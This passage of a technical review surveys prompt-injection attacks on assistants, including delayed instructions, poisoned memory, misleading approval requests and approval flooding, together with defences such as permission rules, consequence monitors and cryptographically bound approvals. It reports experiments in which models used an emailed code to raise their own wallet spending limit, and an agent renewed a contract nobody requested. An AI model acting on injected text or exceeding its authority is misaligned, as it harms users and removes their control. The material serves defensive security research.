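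Neither check is well suited to detect this. A designer who built the same-turn block with emails and web pages in mind might well not count the assistant's own memory as outside content, so the block would treat the turn as clean from the first message of the new session. The reply check would examine the assistant's question and the user's answer, with no sign that an old memory had prompted the question. Solving this requires recording where text came from and keeping that record for as long as the memory lasts.

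*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) set up an experiment to isolate this route. An agent received a malicious instruction in one session that was meant to make it email out a sensitive document in a later one. Each test ran over four sessions, and the software wiped the conversation history between them. Earlier emails survived, but the agents looked them up in only three runs, so the memory store was almost the only way for the instruction to reach a later session. The main experiment had 5,040 runs, with nine open-weight models and six defences. It scored whether the instruction was planted separately from whether the attack succeeded. Defenders need that distinction because an assistant may store an instruction and never act on it, and a defence can step in at either point.

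In Gemini, an apparent "yes" from the user opened features that a delay alone had not. In the 2025 study by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, delayed instructions reached other tools but did not get Gemini to save anything to long-term memory or schedule recurring actions. Yair suspected that Google guarded those features more strictly. When he later got past the reply check, Gemini did both, presumably because the software treated the apparent consent as proof of what the user wanted. According to SafeBreach, the memory belonged to the user's whole Google Workspace account, so a planted entry could carry over from the user's phone to a computer or smart speaker.

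Rehberger found that Gemini displayed a clear notice when it saved a memory, with a link to a page listing everything stored, and he advised people to review that page regularly. Both help only after the memory has been saved, and neither is much use to someone who isn't looking at a screen.

### Whether the user has to cooperate

One objection is that these attacks require a lot from the victim, who must have the assistant read the planted content, continue the conversation and then give a suitable reply. Google rated the issue in Rehberger's memory report as low in likelihood and impact, which is consistent with this objection. Rehberger described the technique as partly social engineering, since the attacker needs the user to keep talking.

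But people give assistants these replies all day. The user doesn't have to visit a strange website, disclose a password or do anything else that security training warns against. Nassi and colleagues call the attacks "1/2-click" because the victim has to ask about emails or meetings but would probably have done so anyway. They say the average user checks these several times a day, but they give no data, and people who often check a calendar don't necessarily do it through an assistant.

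Their risk assessment scores six factors from 0 to 3, including the attacker's equipment and expertise and how much the user has to do, and averages them. Most of the attacks score 2 for user interaction, meaning that a frequent request is enough, and average 2.5 overall, which counts as "very likely". If the user interaction score fell to 0, for attacks that need extensive cooperation, the average would still be 2.17, or "likely". The scale is therefore a poor test of the objection, because an attack that hardly any user would go along with could still be rated likely if the equipment were cheap and the preparation quick.

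A better argument is that an attacker can send the same invitation to many people with almost no extra effort. Some won't ask the assistant about their calendar, and others will end the conversation or say no, but the attacker needs only a few to carry on as usual. The objection is therefore a reason to expect many failed attempts, but it doesn't make it safe to treat an ordinary reply as consent. The objection is stronger when the attacker targets one person and has to wait for the right exchange, although waiting is easy if the planted text stays in the assistant's context or memory.

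The impact of delayed instructions has also grown as assistants have gained tools. When Rehberger described the technique in 2024, he considered its impact on Gemini limited, partly because Google had already closed a route for leaking data. He warned that the impact would be high if Gemini gained tools that could write or post content. By 2025, researchers were using delayed instructions to operate windows and boilers.

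### What the classifier update repaired

The classifier update that Google confirmed in November 2025 was a real fix for users. If the classifier catches the planted text before it can affect the model, the assistant never asks the misleading question, so the weakness of the user's "yes" doesn't matter.

The update doesn't change the assumptions behind the checks. Suppose the classifier misses a fraction *m* of planted messages, and a missed message causes the action with probability *s*. Each message succeeds with probability *m* × *s*. A better classifier lowers *m*, while *s* depends on the model, the user and the check. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the classifier misses 1% of messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good classifier may catch every close copy of a message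 it recognises. But an attacker who rewrites each message after seeing what failed may do better than independent attempts would. Ma and colleagues found that rewritten injections got past a classifier that had stopped all the fixed ones.

In a post about its Workspace defences, Google says it trains its security models on synthetic variants of past attacks so that they also recognise possible mutations. This should make the repair broader than a list of known messages. The post classes user confirmation separately, as a deterministic defence. These defences follow set policies, and Google can change them through simple configuration updates without retraining a model.

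A filter on incoming text also wouldn't by itself remove a false memory or cancel a recurring action that an earlier injection had already set up. In a later session, the model would read that memory from the assistant's own store, which a filter on new messages and notifications might never check.

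## Deciding which actions and combinations of actions need approval

The same-turn block and the reply check apply only to sensitive actions, so the designer has to decide which actions those are. Harmful actions run unchecked if the list is too short, and users see so many prompts that they stop reading them if it is too long. A sensible procedure is to list everything the assistant can do, score each action by how much harm it could do and how easily an attacker could cause it, and then decide whether to allow the action, ask the user first, or forbid it.

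### Listing the actions

The list should contain individual actions, since a single service can offer both harmless and dangerous ones. Reading a calendar and deleting its events, for example, need separate entries. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording the expected effect of each capability and reviewing the list whenever a tool changes. An update may allow a read-only connection to change data, and OpenAI advises keeping any new action switched off until someone has reviewed it.

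Actions that only read data belong on the list too, because nobody can reliably undo a disclosure of private information. OpenAI suggests identifying the most serious outcome each assistant could produce without anyone else making a decision. For an assistant that can freely read the calendar and send messages, that outcome is telling a stranger when the house will be empty.

Some assistants have hundreds of tools, which a language model can help sort. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model label tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 test tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous, the model agreed with human reviewers on the main action for 90.0% and on the full set of actions for 69.0%. This accuracy is good enough for a first draft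 of the list, but a wrong label could exempt a dangerous tool from its rule. Yan's software asks the user when a label is missing or uncertain, and applies the strictest rule when several match.

### Scoring one action

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from a security standard for cars. They rate an attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impacts from negligible to critical, and use the highest of the four ratings as the impact score.

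One of their attacks opened the windows in a user's home. They rated its financial impact negligible and its operational impact minor, since the user can simply close the windows. They rated the safety impact severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The overall impact is therefore critical, the highest of the four ratings, whereas the two low ratings would have pulled an average down.

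The likelihood score averages six factors, and higher numbers mean an easier attack. The table shows the scores for the window-opening attack the researchers carried out, and the scores they expect for it with their recommended mitigations.

| Factor | Without mitigations | With mitigations (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: an AI specialist with a doctorate |
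| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how the defences are built |
| Preparation time | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
| User interaction | 2: a frequent request | 2: a frequent request |
| **Average** | **2.5: very likely** | **1.17: unlikely** |

A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. For example, a critical impact is rated a critical risk if it is very likely and a medium risk if it is unlikely.

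Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk. Their text lists ten of 14 threats in that range, or 71%. The 73% matches 11 of 15, perhaps because the video-streaming attack takes up two rows in their results. They rate every threat as very low to medium risk once mitigations are in place. These mitigations include separating the agents' contexts, limiting chains of tool calls and asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside data.

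The researchers estimated the lower ratings by judging what an attacker would need to get past the combined mitigations. They didn't build the combination and attack it. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes, because "unlikely" ends at 1.2 and their average is 1.17. If an attacker needed three weeks to prepare instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33 and the risk of opening the windows would become high. Yair later got past Gemini's strengthened confirmations. Google's defences weren't identical to the recommended set, so his result doesn't refute the estimate, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

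### From scores to rules

Nearly all the demonstrated attacks have the same likelihood score because they use the same route, so the ranking of actions depends mostly on the impact score. Nassi and colleagues rate the risks but don't turn the ratings into rules. The last column below shows one reasonable way to do that.

| Action | Impact | Risk without mitigations | Estimated risk with mitigations | Possible rule |
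|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete a calendar event | Minor | Medium | Very low | Allow, with a notice and an undo button |
| Turn on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low | Ask, unless the user's own words request it |
| Send meeting details to an outsider | Severe | Very high | Medium | Ask every time |
| Open a window | Critical | Critical | Medium | Ask every time, on a screen |
| Stream video of the user | Critical | Critical | Medium | Forbid, and leave it to the user to start |

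Forbidding an action doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. But the assistant will then refuse even when the user really wants the action, so a ban suits actions that people seldom need an assistant for.

An "allow" rule can also be too broad. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. The rule should allow payments for approved invoices and require approval for any new commitment.

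### The Rule of Two

Rules for single actions don't account for what else the assistant can do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with combinations by sorting an agent's abilities into three properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties within a session. A task that needs all three requires human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The designer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict C by having a person check each draft.

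The calendar and heating assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' invitations, can see a private calendar, and changes the temperature of the house. The designer could hide events from unknown senders or require approval for the heating. Because the rule covers the whole session, the requirement still applies after the user sends another message, unlike the same-turn block. But Meta treats a new session as a fresh start, which is wrong for an assistant whose memory carries a stranger's text from one session to the next.

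Willison (2025), a software developer whose earlier work on data theft helped inspire the rule, praised it in *New prompt injection papers* but objected to Meta's diagram, which originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that combines untrustworthy input with the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

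Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as sensitive. Suppose an assistant reads public web pages and controls the heating. If the designer doesn't class the heating as sensitive, the assistant has only two properties and needs no approval, even though instructions on a web page could make it turn on the boiler. The impact scores help guard against this mistake.

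According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel has said that research already shows attacks working with only two of the properties present, but the article doesn't name the research. The phishing scenario that Nassi and colleagues analysed is a plausible example, because the assistant only has to show a link for the user to click, without changing anything or contacting anyone. They still rated the risk very high. The Rule of Two is therefore a good way to find assistants that need supervision, but satisfying it doesn't make an assistant safe. Meta accepts that designs which satisfy it can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

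### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is hostile. The user sees a hostile request once every 50 days on average. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.95% of the time and will get almost no feedback suggesting that reading is worthwhile.

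If better rules cut the prompts to four a day without removing any hostile ones, the user still sees a hostile prompt every 50 days, but only one prompt in 200 is now hostile, and the user has far more time for each. This helps only if people use that time to pay attention, and the evidence on this is discouraging.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Some reports fall into both groups. People tend to report things that go wrong, so these numbers don't measure how common automatic approval is among all users.

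Some tools use past approvals to decide when they can stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions by software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline. A tool that learned from those clicks would stop asking about actions the person may have approved without paying attention.

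Yan tested whether people do better when they set the rules themselves. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group had a model review the actions for them. A third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

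The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when participants judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under these rules.

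The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with fewer prompts made worse decisions. The agent also overstepped on its own, with no attacker trying to make its requests look convincing. Still, the result is a strong argument against leaving the important rules to users, so designers should forbid the most harmful actions by default.

Asking less often can work well for ordinary mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models how people supervise an agent through a long task. At each check, the user confirms the work so far or finds the error, corrects it and has the agent redo the later steps. The model places checks to minimize the expected total time, including time spent on interruptions and repeated work. In an experiment, 48 people tried both these intermediate checks and a single check at the end. 81% preferred the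 intermediate checks, which reduced task time by 13.54%.

Those findings are useful for steps the agent can redo. They don't tell a designer when to ask about opening a window or sending a message, because checking after either action is too late. Zhou and colleagues also studied the agent's accidental errors, which a user can often recognise from the result, whereas an attacker would try to make the result look normal.

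### Harm spread over several permitted actions

Even a well-chosen rule for each action can miss the combined effect of several actions, as with the two-degree changes to the heating. Suppose the assistant may pay up to 100 without asking, and an injected instruction leads it to make four payments of 90. The table compares a limit on each payment with a limit on the total.

| Payment | Limit of 100 per payment | Total if all go through | Limit of 100 in total |
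|---|---|---|---|
| First, 90 | Allows | 90 | Allows |
| Second, 90 | Allows | 180 | Asks |
| Third, 90 | Allows | 270 | Asks |
| Fourth, 90 | Allows | 360 | Asks |

The per-payment limit lets 360 leave the account without approval, while the cumulative limit lets only the first 90 through. Under the cumulative limit, the software allows payment *n* without approval only if *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ 100, where each *p* is the amount of one payment.

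The designer still has to choose when to reset the total to zero. If it resets each time the user approves a payment, the third payment goes through and the attacker gets 180 without the system asking the user. If it resets every day, the attacker can take 90 a day for four days. Adding a monthly limit to the daily one would catch this, but the user would have to answer more questions about legitimate spending.

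The software must also keep the total somewhere the model can't alter it. OpenAI recommends putting each limit as close as possible to the system it protects, so the payment service would enforce the payment limit. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that sign documents and software with cryptographic keys. Each session has a maximum number of signatures, and software outside the model counts them. However low the maximum is, one signature on the wrong document can do all the damage, so the system also asks a person for approval whenever the operator has not specified in advance exactly what the agent may sign.

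Totals and counts don't work for actions of different kinds, and writing a rule for every combination is impractical, since 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. OpenAI advises testing combinations that create an obvious route to harm, such as access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send it out. Requiring approval for every outgoing message once the assistant has read something private would close that route, but it would also produce many of the prompts that tire people out.

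### Approval by consequence

A more selective method is to judge what an action would accomplish given everything that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

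Their system records every tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's own description. It also records what each file came from. If the agent writes a file *z*′ using the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of sources behind a file. The report therefore counts as derived from the raw invoices even if the agent copied only part of them. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete.

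Hossain and colleagues first tested the monitor as an automatic barrier that blocked both violations and unknowns. They ran two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 120 malicious and 120 harmless cases each. The barrier cut malicious cases with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks. In a separate test of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69. A version with no record of how the effects had accumulated caught only 16, which is good evidence that the record matters.

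They also tested whether the same information helps people. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
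| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging that information around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen arranged this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

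Even with the best screen, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe, which should have kept them alert. In the earlier example, only one in 2,000 was unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Careful reading, at 33.2 seconds per prompt, would also take about 22 minutes a day for 40 prompts, twice as long as with the short description. An incorrect summary could also mislead people who trust it, but the study didn't test this.

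The monitor was tested on scripted cases, and it caught fewer violations when the attacks were designed to get around it. It caught 60 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps, and only 51 when parts of the record were missing. Blocking whenever the verdict was unknown then cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The software would then settle the clear cases by itself, and the user would get fewer but harder prompts.

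## Tying an approval to the exact action

Showing the user the right requests achieves little if the user's approval doesn't apply to the action that then runs. An agent under an attacker's control might supply the approval itself, or get approval for one action and carry out another. Under the criterion in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers only the action that executes.

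The earlier examples showed that a typed "yes" in the agent's own chat fails on both counts. A one-time code on the user's phone isn't tied to a particular action, so if the user types it into the chat, the agent can use it to release any call that is waiting for a code.

### The rule for online payments

European payment law already includes the second half of the criterion under the name dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 regulation, requires payment providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, to generate a code specific to both, and to accept the code only for that amount and payee. A code for paying a bookshop 40 euros therefore can't release 4,000 euros to someone else. The regulation does not prescribe a technology but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions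 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

A single approval for a batch of payments has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. A batch might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. An email with several recipients raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and it also has details that a payment lacks, such as a body and attachments. Approval for an assistant's action therefore has to cover every detail of the tool call.

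### From the tool call to the signature

*Approve What, Exactly?* includes a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Every sensitive action has to pass through a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway holds the credentials for sending email or moving money, so the agent can't go around it. A request then passes through six steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the agent's tool call in a standard form, Δ. It converts email addresses to lower case, writes file paths out in full, gives every value a type such as "recipient" or "amount", and refuses any argument that the tool doesn't define. The agent's explanation of the call is not part of Δ.
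2. The gateway computes a digest, *h* = SHA-256(Δ). SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the text changes the number, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same number.
3. The gateway consults its policy, which may allow the call, refuse it or require approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
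4. The gateway builds an approval card from Δ and shows it on the user's phone, without passing it through the agent.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that commits to *h*, the reference number and a random value that the gateway uses only once. The agent has no access to the signing key.
6. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ.

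If the agent resubmits the call with different details, Δ′, then SHA-256(Δ′) ≠ *h* and nothing runs.

The standard form has to be consistent, or harmless differences in notation will change the digest. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which binds approvals in a similar way, writes decimal numbers as Python does. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in software written in another programming language. A mismatch like this blocks a legitimate action but doesn't let a wrong one through.

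The digest ensures that the approved call is the one that runs, but people can't read a digest, so the user depends on the card to see what they are approving. ASU's card lists every recipient in its title and shows each value with its type. It also displays invisible characters and separates names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

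### One email with two recipients

Suppose the user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss. A compromised agent prepares that email but adds a blind copy to an outside address, then describes the action as sending the report to the boss, which is true but incomplete. The table goes through each part of the call.

| Part of the call | The agent's description | The card built from the call |
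|---|---|---|
| Recipient: the boss | Included | In the title and the list of details |
| Blind copy: the outside address | Missing | In the title and the list of details, with a note that there are two recipients |
| Subject: "Weekly report" | Included | In the list of details |
| Body: the text of the email | Only the name of the report file | In the list of details |

The outside address is part of Δ, so it affects both the card and the digest. If the user had approved an email to the boss alone, the signature would contain a different digest and couldn't release this version.

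*Approve What, Exactly?* gave both views of this email to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

### Attacks after the user has approved

The researchers compared nine settings of one gateway, from no approval to the full ASU design. Programs with fixed rules stood in for the user in most of the tests, and language models did in the rest, so the results don't show how often real people would catch an attack.

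In 27,108 scripted trials, a fully compromised agent tried one technique at a time. Further tests used AgentDojo. For each of 609 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, the software submitted the calls that a correct solution would make, with the attacker's calls inserted among them. Because no model was running the agent, the results show only how well each kind of approval works once an injection has taken control of an agent, not how often that happens.

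Four of the scripted attacks took place after the user had approved something. They included changing the call, reusing an old approval and extending a standing permission to a new recipient. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, and none succeeded against ASU. ASU's design rules these attacks out, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works as intended.

Many tools that developers use don't offer this protection. In an audit of ten agent frameworks, the researchers could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only the action the user had approved, and a fourth did so unless someone could edit its stored session. The other four would run a changed action. Five mechanisms also ran an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves. Binding is practical, since Microsoft's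 toolkit and Google's Agent Payments Protocol both resisted changes after approval.

### Misleading descriptions

Tying an approval to the exact call can't help if the agent's description leads the user to approve the wrong call. In one set of AgentDojo tests, the agent presented the attacker's call as the one the user wanted. The attack succeeded in 54% of pairs when the approver saw only the agent's description (95% interval 42% to 65%), and in 3% when the approver saw ASU's card (0% to 11%). The attacks that succeeded with the card all used actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page.

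Those figures come from a simulated approver that compared the whole card with what the user's task should have produced. No person could do this so reliably, so the 3% is a best case. Another simulated approver read only the main fields and sometimes missed differences. For example, the researchers assumed it would overlook a small change in an email address 20% of the time. With this approver, false descriptions succeeded in every scripted trial without ASU's card and in 10% of trials with it. For the approver that believed whatever the agent wrote, removing the agent's explanation from the card cut the attack success rate from 54% to 5%.

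They also tested a card showing only the payee and the amount, as in the payment rules. When the agent described its actions honestly, the less careful approver let through 20% of AgentDojo attacks with this card and 6% with the full one. An injected email can do harm through an extra recipient or the message text, and the shorter card showed neither.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. This avoids approval fatigue, but the model can still decide badly if it sees poor evidence. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 legitimate requests that looked somewhat suspicious, such as an email the user did want sent to two people. Each model saw the agent's description, the card with the agent's explanation, and the card without it. With repeated runs, this produced 6,120 decisions.

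The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. The hardest attacks to catch on the card were those that replaced one plausible value with another, but the models still caught 88% of them. Unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent, the models did about equally well with and without the agent's explanation below the card.

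The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals happened because the researchers had used placeholders instead of real email text. Of the 103 refusals, 88 gave a placeholder as the reason, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders explain much less of the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the catch rate would still be 92%.

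A card built from the call is therefore a large improvement for automated approvers, but the exact rates are less certain because the researchers wrote a small set of attacks by hand and did not revise them after seeing which failed. An approver that reads the body of an email also reads text that an attacker may have written for it. The test included some such text, but a determined attacker could keep rewriting it until it worked.

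### Floods, standing permissions and second devices

An attacker who can't change an approved action can still request approval repeatedly. In the scripted trials, this succeeded every time against the less careful simulated approver when ASU's limits were off, and 45% to 60% of the time when they were on. The default limits allow one pending card per session and lock the agent out after three denials. Someone who wrongly approves one request in five would still approve at least one of three about 49% of the time.

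ASU also lets users approve similar actions in advance. Recipients, accounts and file paths must stay the same, but the user can leave an amount open up to a limit. The permission expires after a set time or number of uses. In the scenario that tested them, these permissions cut attack success from 20% to zero for the less careful approver, because the agent could no longer change the recipient unnoticed. For an approver that sometimes clicked "approve" without reading, they raised attack success from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved the later uses.

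The phone made no measurable difference. A card on the agent's own computer performed as well as ASU in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The other three combinations differed only because the version without a phone didn't offer standing permissions. But the attacker couldn't alter what the computer displayed in any of the tests, and such tampering is the main danger a separate device addresses.

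### What three designs trust

ASU's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The user must decide from the card and not from the agent's explanation, only the user may register the first signing key, and the page that shows the card must be trustworthy. The last assumption matters because the phone's security hardware signs the digest without displaying the action. Using Tamarin, the protocol-checking program, the researchers proved that the binding holds under all three assumptions and found an attack whenever they dropped one.

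*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a web browser. The design assumes the user's computer can be trusted. A web page can put any label on a button, so the software ignores the label and reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form. It shows these details on a card in the browser's own interface, outside the page, with "deny" as the default. The card includes a warning if the user's instruction didn't mention the recipient or amount, or if the user only asked for information. When the browser submits the form, the software compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the action if either has changed.

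Irshad and colleagues ran 293 trials on 24 scenarios with five models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases without any confirmation, in 72% when the confirmation repeated the button's label, and in none with the card. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without it (80%). If the four test conditions were about equal in size, the card faced roughly 40 attack trials, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

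The simulated user in these trials refused every action that carried a warning. The zero therefore shows that the software blocked or warned about every attack the agents attempted, but not that a person would heed the warning. In the trials with button labels, the simulated user refused only if the label contained one of five alarming words that did not appear in the task. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 72% and zero to the information on the screen, but some of it could come from the different refusal rules.

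Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) trust much less in *I-HITL* ("inalienable human-in-the-loop"), where they assume that the agent controls the user's entire computer. Their experiments show why an approval has to be out of the agent's reach. Circle offers cryptocurrency wallets for agents, and raising a wallet's spending limit requires a code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave ten models access to such a wallet and the owner's inbox, then asked them to pay invoices that exceeded the limit. With no attacker involved, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 used the emailed code to raise its own limit at least once in 20 runs. When asked only to summarise an inbox that contained an attacker's emails, five models raised the limit and paid the attacker. Circle now warns users not to give agents unrestricted access to the inbox that receives the codes.

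The researchers define approval binding as follows. Let *m* be an action and π the proof of approval that reaches the service. For every pair (*m*, π) that an attacker can produce,

if Verify(*m*, π) = 1, then Approved(*m*) = 1.

The service should accept a proof that the user approved an action only if the user saw that action and approved it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee this when the only parties are the user, the compromised computer and the service. The computer can run its own copy of the user's side of the protocol and answer "yes", so the service receives exactly the messages that a real approval would produce.

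A device outside the agent's reach can solve this only if it can show the user something the agent can't read or receive something from the user that the agent can't forge. The same must hold between the device and the service. A security key without a screen is not enough, because pressing its button confirms to the service only that the user agreed to something, and the compromised computer controlled what the user saw.

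Their own design, Countersign, is a phone app that shows the action and asks for a fingerprint or face scan. The service uses evidence from Apple or Google to check that the app is genuine and that the signing key can't leave the phone. The check on the key also stops users from giving it to their agent to avoid being asked. On iPhones, however, the service can't detect whether someone has removed the operating system's protections.

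The table compares the three designs.

| | ASU | Verifiable Action Card | Countersign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be trustworthy | The gateway, the approval page and the user's phone | The user's computer, the browser and the code that carries out actions | The service, the phone and its operating system, and Apple's or Google's checks |
| What may be hostile | The agent and the computer it runs on | The web page and anything the model writes | The user's whole computer, and a user who wants the agent to do the approving |
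| What the researchers measured | Attacks on several kinds of approval | Attacks on a browser agent with and without the card | Whether models bypass an existing wallet's approval step, not how Countersign performs |
| Who approved | Simulated users and language models | Simulated users | Nobody, as the models obtained the codes themselves |

The proof and ASU's result for the phone don't conflict, because they assume different attackers. If an injection can mislead the model but can't affect the rest of the computer, a separate dialog on the same screen may be enough. That could well be true of the calendar and heating assistant. An agent that runs commands or controls the browser might be able to operate the dialog or change what it shows, so a second device is easier to justify for such an agent.

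### What binding repairs in a chat "yes"

In the three-turn example, the user said "yes" without taking in the question about the heating, and the reply check accepted it. With a bound approval, the heating would not come on unless the user approved a card built from the proposed call.

Approving the card would let that call run once. The assistant couldn't raise the temperature afterwards or reuse the approval the next day. If the approval had to come from the user's phone, a stranger typing in the chat couldn't supply it. Whoever influenced the proposal would still have chosen its details, but the user could see them all before answering.

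This protection adds steps for the user. In ordinary AgentDojo tasks, ASU required 0.75 approvals per task on average, while the Verifiable Action Card required 0.94 per legitimate task. A card is also of little use to someone who is driving. The software could read the stored call aloud, but none of the three research teams tested this.

### A harmful action shown truthfully

Binding an approval to the exact action can't help a user who asks for the heating to be timed for their first meeting if a stranger has added a false early meeting to the calendar. The confirmation card correctly shows the heating coming on at five, the digest matches and the signature is genuine. Even a card that described the action more accurately wouldn't reveal the false entry.

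*Approve What, Exactly?* excludes cases in which someone knowingly approves a harmful action that the card shows truthfully. Breckenridge and colleagues also leave open whether users read and understand what they approve. This gap is serious in practice, because people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues still approved many unsafe requests when the screen showed the exact details.

The Verifiable Action Card also warns about recipients and amounts that the user never mentioned. A similar warning about the heating time wouldn't help much, because the user's request never includes a time, so the warning would appear even on mornings when the early meeting is real. To spot the problem, the user would need to know who put the meeting on the calendar, which the tool call doesn't include.

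## Tracking untrusted text across turns and sessions

The calendar service has a record of who added the early meeting, but the assistant's software can easily lose that record when it puts the event into the model's context. A provenance label, stored outside the model, preserves the source of a piece of text or data. If the software keeps the label for as long as the text can influence the assistant, and applies it to everything the model derives from that text, an attacker gains nothing by delaying an instruction until a later turn.

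### Rules for labels and for actions

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out precise rules for such labels. Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s and restricts where data may go. In its simplest form, every piece of text is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). System text and the user's messages start as T, and anything a stranger could have written starts as U. The label of an output *y* made from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

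ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ)

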